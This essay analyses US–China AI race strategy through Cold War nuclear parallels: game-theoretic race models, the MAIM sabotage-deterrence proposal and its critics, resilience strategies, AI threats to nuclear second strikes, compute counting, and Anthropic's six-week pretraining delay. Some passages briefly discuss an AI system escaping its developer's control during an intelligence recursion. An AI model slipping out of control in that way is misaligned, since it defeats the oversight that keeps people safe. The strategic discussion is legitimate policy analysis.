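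| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When the danger is set at 10, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (66 instead of 60) or accelerates (50 instead of 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. When the danger is set at 25, a country does best by doing whatever its rival does, so holding back is rational if it trusts its rival enough.

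The same payoffs show how much trust is enough. If *P* is the chance that the rival will accelerate, and *g* is the gain from accelerating, a country should hold back as long as

*P* < 1 − *g*/*c*

This is Schelling's condition for peace, with *g*/*c* in place of *h*, the value of surprise. When the gain (*g*) is 16 and the loss from the danger (*c*) is 25, a country should accelerate if it sees more than a 36 per cent chance that its rival will. If the loss were 80, it could hold back until that chance reached 80 per cent.

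Both governments also have to recognize the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 25 percent and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, Beijing will accelerate. Knowing this, Washington should accelerate too, even though it is right to be worried.

The game assumes that one country's acceleration creates all the danger, so a second country that accelerates adds none. This assumption makes the game more pessimistic than it needs to be. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty projects might be more dangerous than one. If the danger to each country were 25 with one hasty project and 45 with two, a country should hold back even if its rival accelerated, because joining in would gain it 16 but add 20 to the danger it faced.

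Governments can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual care is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*)(*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *C* is a country's return per round when both are careful, and *F* is its return when it alone accelerates. With a gain of 16, a danger of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI appearing in each round, a careful country has to earn about 0.7 more per round than a lone accelerator for care to be stable. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is distant. But the faster developer may well earn more in the meantime, since customers want the best model. In that case, only a larger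 danger can make care stable.

Countries can also agree to hold back on AI development until one of them cheats, and to accelerate permanently after that. This can work even when cheating would bring a short-term gain, but only if each country can detect cheating by the others. The threat of acceleration weakens as AGI comes closer, because less time remains to punish cheating.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reached bleaker results with a game that includes sabotage. The two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game made the competition worse, as did adding sudden new weapons or pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root included shared risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI or its spread to dangerous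 groups. Root disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether repetition helps, but both find that shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals that are likely to sabotage each other anyway might be able to use the threat as a deterrent. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed such an arrangement, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It was the central part of a strategy that also called for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces.

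*Superintelligence Strategy* starts with a country about to hand AI research over to AI systems, a step the paper calls an intelligence recursion. The country may quickly reach superintelligence and build weapons nobody else can match, or it may lose control of the system and put everyone in danger. Either prospect gives other governments a reason to stop the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil its training runs, and could go as far as bombing its data centres. A government that expects such attacks has less reason to try for dominance.

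Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in 2025, think AI projects are easy targets. Data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies was lax at the time. A powerful country could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

Some AI strategists accept that an unorganised threat of sabotage could lead to panic. They want governments to agree on a ladder of increasingly serious acts of sabotage, talk regularly about what would provoke them, and let others verify where their chips are and how they use their data centres. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

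MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side's vulnerability helped to restrain it. The ABM Treaty preserved that vulnerability by leaving cities exposed, much as MAIM would leave data centres exposed. But in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the nuclear balance was stable because neither side could disarm the other and both could retaliate, whereas under MAIM both sides would stand ready to strike first.

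Mazarr is right about the theory, because Schelling wanted forces that could punish an attack but not disarm the enemy, while MAIM depends on being able to disable the enemy's AI project. MAIM's closest parallel in American nuclear history is the preventive war that Eisenhower rejected in 1955, although most sabotage would be far less destructive.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede this. They describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say the parallel with mutual assured destruction was a teaching device, and they base their argument on the features of AI. Treating MAIM as pre-emption partly answers *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that countries could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But Hendrycks and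 Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and it would do this poorly if the rival saw only an unexplained malfunction.

Mazarr had already criticised MAIM in an essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A country that carries on at least has a chance of succeeding, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it.

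Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments should aim the threat at the riskiest methods, above all a recursion. This helps if avoiding those methods lets a country keep a valuable AI industry that it would otherwise have put at risk. They add that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. Others could then consider "sober next steps". Those steps presumably include open attacks, which MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

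A threat of this kind also requires each country to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss the signs of a decisive advance, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months or years.

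They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how devastating, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a failed power grid, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether an AI system was doing research with too little supervision.

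Their most persuasive reply is that the race, not MAIM, creates the danger, because intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever strategists recommend. But governments do not always act on the incentives a race creates, as Eisenhower showed when he decided against preventive war. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that a declared policy of sabotage would make such restraint harder by creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

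### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons, and avoid using AI in ways that suggest a wish to dominate.
2. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, its ability to trace attacks, and its warning of systems that are slipping out of control.
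3. It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
4. It would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage, by dispersing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to work through disruption.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important of these. He wants it to serve the same purpose as secure nuclear forces, by convincing any attacker that the United States could still retaliate. The precedent is the US effort after 1954 to protect its bombers and missiles. Mazarr plays down what came afterwards by describing the two governments as "toying" with weapons suited to a first strike, when the United States spent decades tracking Soviet submarines and building missiles that could destroy silos.

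His strategy depends on AI progressing gradually. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to be far better at some tasks than others. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. There would then be no single moment that offered a chance to dominate or that justified an attack. He is more worried about a series of smaller shocks, such as a terrorist making a new pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own, and threats against Chinese data centres would do little to prevent those. He admits that governments might behave differently if they believed in a sudden threshold.

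*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy intended not to depend on predicting how AGI will arrive. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the AI race and keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

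AI strategists draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A nuclear force that can survive an attack does not have to launch on warning of one. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough in AI would have less reason to attack for fear of it.

Mueller explained much of the reasoning in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A government can discourage attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, by threatening to punish the attacker, or by giving a rival reasons to prefer peace. The threat of punishment may deter a missile strike on American data centres, which no country could carry out anonymously, but it is less likely to deter quiet sabotage. Protection helps against both, and most protective measures do little to help a country attack anyone else. But they are expensive, and the government or its companies must pay for them before any attack occurs.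 An attacker can also look for whatever remains unprotected.

Mueller adds that China may prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, rather than attack, then steal their research and put the technology to better use. If so, espionage would be a greater threat to the United States than sabotage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that a resilient country could fall behind early and still pull ahead later.

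### Whether a patient country could catch up

Critics of resilience doubt that a country relying on it would get a later chance to compete. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review that mostly praises Rideout, objects that resilience may not keep a country competitive once AI can improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more fully that such self-improvement could carry one country to superintelligence and leave its rivals "in the dust".

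Suppose one country is six months ahead when it automates its research and begins doing ten years' work every year. By the time the other country automates, the leader has done five years' research. But the follower now works just as fast and can do that research in six months, so it is still only six months behind. It stays behind for good only if it cannot copy the method, or if the leader uses its advantage to stop it, for instance by attacking its data centres or cutting off its supply of chips.

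The dispute is therefore mostly about what a country could do in a few months with a large research lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might build overwhelming weapons, perhaps even ones that defeat nuclear retaliation. Mazarr thinks many of its discoveries would not yet have been tested or put into production. If he is right, Rideout's plan to counter new weapons looks practical, because the follower has time to respond. Otherwise, protecting data centres would not be enough.

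In Abraham and colleagues' game, resilience would raise *B*, the payoff to the country that comes second. If *B* rose from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8. That is less than the smaller danger of 10, so a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 20 per cent likely to accelerate. The threat of sabotage could have the same effect by raising the careful country's chance of being first from 30 to 40 per cent. But a government can start building resilience without knowing what its rival is doing, whereas sabotage works only if the government finds the right project in time.

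The two approaches conflict over whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic. Mueller doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Cold War theory favoured protecting weapons and leaving cities exposed, but it does not settle the matter because a data centre partly resembles both. Protection can also alarm a rival, as American silos alarmed Soviet officers. Chinese officials might be just as suspicious of a heavily defended data centre, because the defences that protect an ordinary AI industry would also protect a recursion.

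## Where the comparison between nuclear forces and AI holds and where it fails

American governments found nuclear restraint easiest when extra weapons added little, when a secure second strike made mistakes survivable, when each side could count the other's forces, and when a weapon had few powerful backers. Most of these conditions hold poorly for AI. The main exception is the second strike, because the nuclear forces that made restraint safer in the Cold War still exist. Unless AI makes those forces vulnerable, they limit what a country could gain from a lead in AI.

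### Whether more capability stops paying

A nuclear planner eventually runs out of targets, which is why McNamara saw little use for extra Minuteman missiles. The uses of AI have no such limit. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe compare AI to electricity, which changed both civilian industry and war. A better AI model can have new uses and customers, and unlike a warhead, it can help to design its successor.

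The benefits of more capable AI may arrive slowly, as Mazarr expects. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb a technology often matters more than its ability to invent it. Such delays postpone the benefits without removing them, so they give a government little reason to stop pursuing more capable AI.

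The returns are most likely to level off when a country tries to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can keep bidding even if it is poorer and its army is losing.

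However, nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect that a country with a monopoly on AGI could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of disputed regions, even if it could not safely invade the rivals themselves. Those gains would be valuable to a government that cares about Taiwan or the South China Sea. AI is therefore more like missile accuracy, which the United States gave up for only a few years, than like the thousandth Minuteman missile, which added little to an already large force.

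### What could serve as a second strike

In 1966 McNamara could risk underestimating the Soviet force because he expected Polaris to survive an attack. An AI equivalent of Polaris would let a government misjudge a rival's progress, or fall behind, without disaster. Backup copies of models and spare data centres would help a country resume its research after an attack, as advocates of resilience want. But they would not let it threaten the attacker with anything comparable to the loss of the attacker's cities.

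The United States can already threaten an invader with nuclear retaliation. If China reached AGI first but American submarines remained hidden, China still could not invade the United States without risking its own destruction. A government that mainly fears conquest can therefore accept some delay in developing AGI for the sake of safety.

Nuclear forces offer less reassurance about other dangers from AI. Fearon thinks the worst effects of AI on security will probably come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists without a territory have little to fear from a nuclear missile. Nuclear forces also don't help a country that loses control of its own AI.

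### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could defeat a rival's second strike. It could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop whatever the rival fires back.

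Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, and radar barely penetrates seawater. AI might make them easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

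Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. The other side could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines underwater, or keep its submarines near home behind its own sensors. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. The Modern War Institute essay adds that AI could also help the side that is hiding, for example by running drones that imitate a submarine.

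Fearon's main argument is that an attacker could not be certain enough of destroying every weapon. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and mobile launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all, if those chances are independent. To be 99 per cent sure of complete success, it needs a 99.99 per cent chance against each target. Real failures would not be independent, since one breakthrough might expose every submarine, or a software fault might cause the whole attack to fail. But nobody could learn which was more likely by testing the attack in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's estimate of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

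Attacks on command networks have a similar problem. A government can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and give its crews random codes on paper. Cutting communications would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side recovered.

Fearon argues that a country facing a very good missile defence could use missiles that change course at random, or deliver bombs without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American defences. A desperate government might even smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

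These responses make Fearon's case convincing, but several are frightening, because nuclear deterrence could survive AI and still become more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might also let more officers order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically if their leaders are killed. In Schelling's game, such measures keep *h*, the value of surprise, low by making retaliation more certain. But they also raise *P*, the chance that the other side attacks, because they create more ways for a war to start by accident.

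### Whether a disarming strike could become affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the cost of a disarming attack has protected second-strike forces more than physical limits have. An attacker has to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and stop any missiles that survive. Its leaders also have to overcome their horror of using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

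The argument depends on the cost ratio that the Pentagon studied in 1964. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold reduction he actually predicts would only make the two weapons equally expensive.

Even a tenfold reduction in cost would be hard to achieve. Pimpale reports that research and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending at two space launch companies. If AI made all of that work free, production costs would still have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some production costs would fall, because the price of many components is largely the cost of engineering and testing, but rockets would still need materials, factories and test flights.

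Cheap interceptors would be most useful against the few missiles that survived a first strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an internet forum, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile. At that rate, stopping 16 missiles fired together from one submarine would take about 26,000 interceptors, which would cost about $260 billion at $10 million each or $26 billion at $1 million each. A rich country could afford $26 billion. But even at $1 million per interceptor, it could not afford to stop hundreds of missiles, so it would first have to destroy almost all of the enemy's submarines and launchers.

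The attacker would also need to stay ahead long enough to build all this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome was about three years. Unless the American lead grew much longer, China would have comparable AI before the United States finished building the system, and could use that AI to design countermeasures.

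Russia is in a weaker position because it has little advanced AI, despite its large arsenal. The forum essay argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that a country without its own AI cannot use that time to catch up. It predicts that small nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for China and the United States, and weaker for countries that could not counter a rival's new technology with their own. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also acknowledge that very sudden progress in AI could change their conclusions.

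Even if a disarming strike never becomes possible, Pimpale writes, governments that expect one may build more weapons, rely more on launching on warning and attack one another's AI industries. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but also worries about what frightened governments might do in a crisis.

### Whether rivals can count what matters

Brundage proposes counting computing power. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a few companies make. Most of these chips come from a supply chain that runs through Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of construction and electricity.

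Each chip can perform only a limited number of calculations per second. If inspectors know how many chips a company has and what most of them have been doing, they can work out how much computing power is unaccounted for. Suppose they can account for 95 per cent of the computing power of 100,000 chips. Over a year, the other 5 per cent could do as much work as 60,000 chips in a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much computing a forbidden project would need.

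Brundage admits that counting chips is not enough. A company can rent them in another country, and outsiders cannot easily see what a data centre is doing. Better algorithms also let the same chips produce a more capable model. If algorithms doubled the useful output of each chip every year, total output could grow eightfold in three years under a fixed ceiling on chips. MIRVs similarly allowed the United States to add warheads under a fixed ceiling on Minuteman missiles.

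Vaynman and Volpe think the difficulty is more basic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and are closely connected. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but checking an AI model properly may require its algorithms, its training data and details of how people use it. That could expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses, and governments would rather compete than reveal so much.

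AI could also make other weapons harder to identify. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a robotic cargo ship carrying missiles might look like any other cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would keep military systems recognisable. Members might distinguish these systems with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and supply military AI only to countries that did the same. There is some precedent in long-range missiles and space rockets, which began with similar launch sites but became easy to tell apart once governments moved the missiles into remote silos.

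Brundage is partly discussing a different problem from Vaynman and Volpe. Counting chips might support a limit on the size of AI projects, whatever their purpose. The cartel would help governments tell an AI-guided weapon from a civilian machine, but would do little about a company whose commercial research produced a dangerous system. Vaynman and Volpe say their plan works only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating, but advocates of a race expect AGI to provide such an advantage.

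Counting may not work at all for the most feared development, superintelligence. In 1949, American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent signal when someone first builds superintelligence, and even its developers may take time to recognise it.

### Who could decide to hold back

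Private companies have more control over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. Defence contractors lobbied for weapons but could not deploy them on their own. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, could reject the Air Force's requests for missiles, and Congress could refuse to pay for them. AI companies decide what to train and when to release it, and their revenue doesn't depend on a vote in Congress. Brundage found that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

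In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Each company would give up less under a rule that bound its competitors too than by accepting limits alone. Vaynman and Volpe note that the American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if excluded from regulated markets. AI companies might similarly accept limits to keep selling to governments. Rules would be less effective for models that developers have already published for anyone to download, because no company can recall every copy, whereas the United States could remove warheads from its own Minuteman missiles.

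AI as a whole already has far more powerful backers than MIRV did in 1969, but particular future steps in its development may have fewer. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement, that it may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it. Fully automated AI research is therefore closer to the Mark 19 warhead at the stage when Packard could still postpone it.

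### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy). No incident had prompted the delay. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work.

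Anthropic paused one training run but not its research, so the delay has only a small effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

| | Limit of 1,000 Minutemen | Anthropic's delay |
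|---|---|---|
| Who held back | A national government | One of several competing companies |
| Scale | 1,000 missiles instead of the 2,300 the Air Force wanted | At least six weeks for one model |
| Main motive | Little gain from more missiles, and risk of an arms race | Time to improve security and alignment |
| What continued | Better accuracy and more warheads per missile | Research and the sale of existing models |
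| Time needed to reverse it | About 26 months from order to missile | Almost none, since the delay was due to end in January |

The delay was much smaller and easier to reverse than the missile limit, but it may have been a greater competitive sacrifice. McNamara stopped with a lead of about three to one, while Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The number of days also doesn't fully measure the benefit. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, that improvement will outlast the delay.

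A rule that slowed research itself would do more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both sets of estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. In both, waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

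Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions by each company. Lifland doubts that American companies could slow down long enough without an agreement that includes China.

### The closest precedents

Packard's postponement of the Mark 19 is the best match for Anthropic's delay. Both decisions were temporary, concerned a system that nobody had built yet, and allowed research to continue. But Packard wanted to protect talks with Moscow, while Anthropic was not trying to reassure a rival. A limit on AI chips would be more like the Minuteman ceiling, because each side could count the hardware while its performance kept improving.

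The ABM Treaty is the most useful model for protecting nuclear retaliation from AI. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap interceptors and tracking satellites. These take time to build and are hard to hide, like the large radars that the ABM Treaty restricted, so the two governments would not have to agree on how to inspect an AI model. He doubts that a country with a large lead would sign. The United States did sign the ABM Treaty in 1972, but by then its missile defence was losing support at home.

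The closest Cold War parallel to a ban on fully automated AI research is the ban on MIRV tests that Gerard Smith proposed in 1969. In both cases the leader would have to stop shortly before gaining a large advantage, and an agreement would lose much of its value once the leader had gained it. Nixon rejected Smith's proposal, which is a discouraging precedent. A ban on AI research would also be harder to verify, because each side could watch the other's missile tests, but nobody has a comparable way to watch an AI system improve itself inside a data centre.

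Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose guide to a verified slowdown in AI research. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such a plan would need both the United States and China. The 1987 treaty on these missiles removed whole types, such as Pershing II, so each side knew what the other had to destroy, but a slowdown in AI research has no equally clear object to remove or count.

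No Cold War episode resembles a decision about a system that might escape its developer's control. The Modern War Institute essay notes that nuclear security depends on controlling people, while AI safety also depends on controlling the system itself. Accidents aside, an American missile endangered Americans mainly through what it might lead the Soviet Union to do, whereas an AI system could harm the country that built it even if no rival reacted. A government that took this danger seriously would have a reason to hold back whether or not its rival did.
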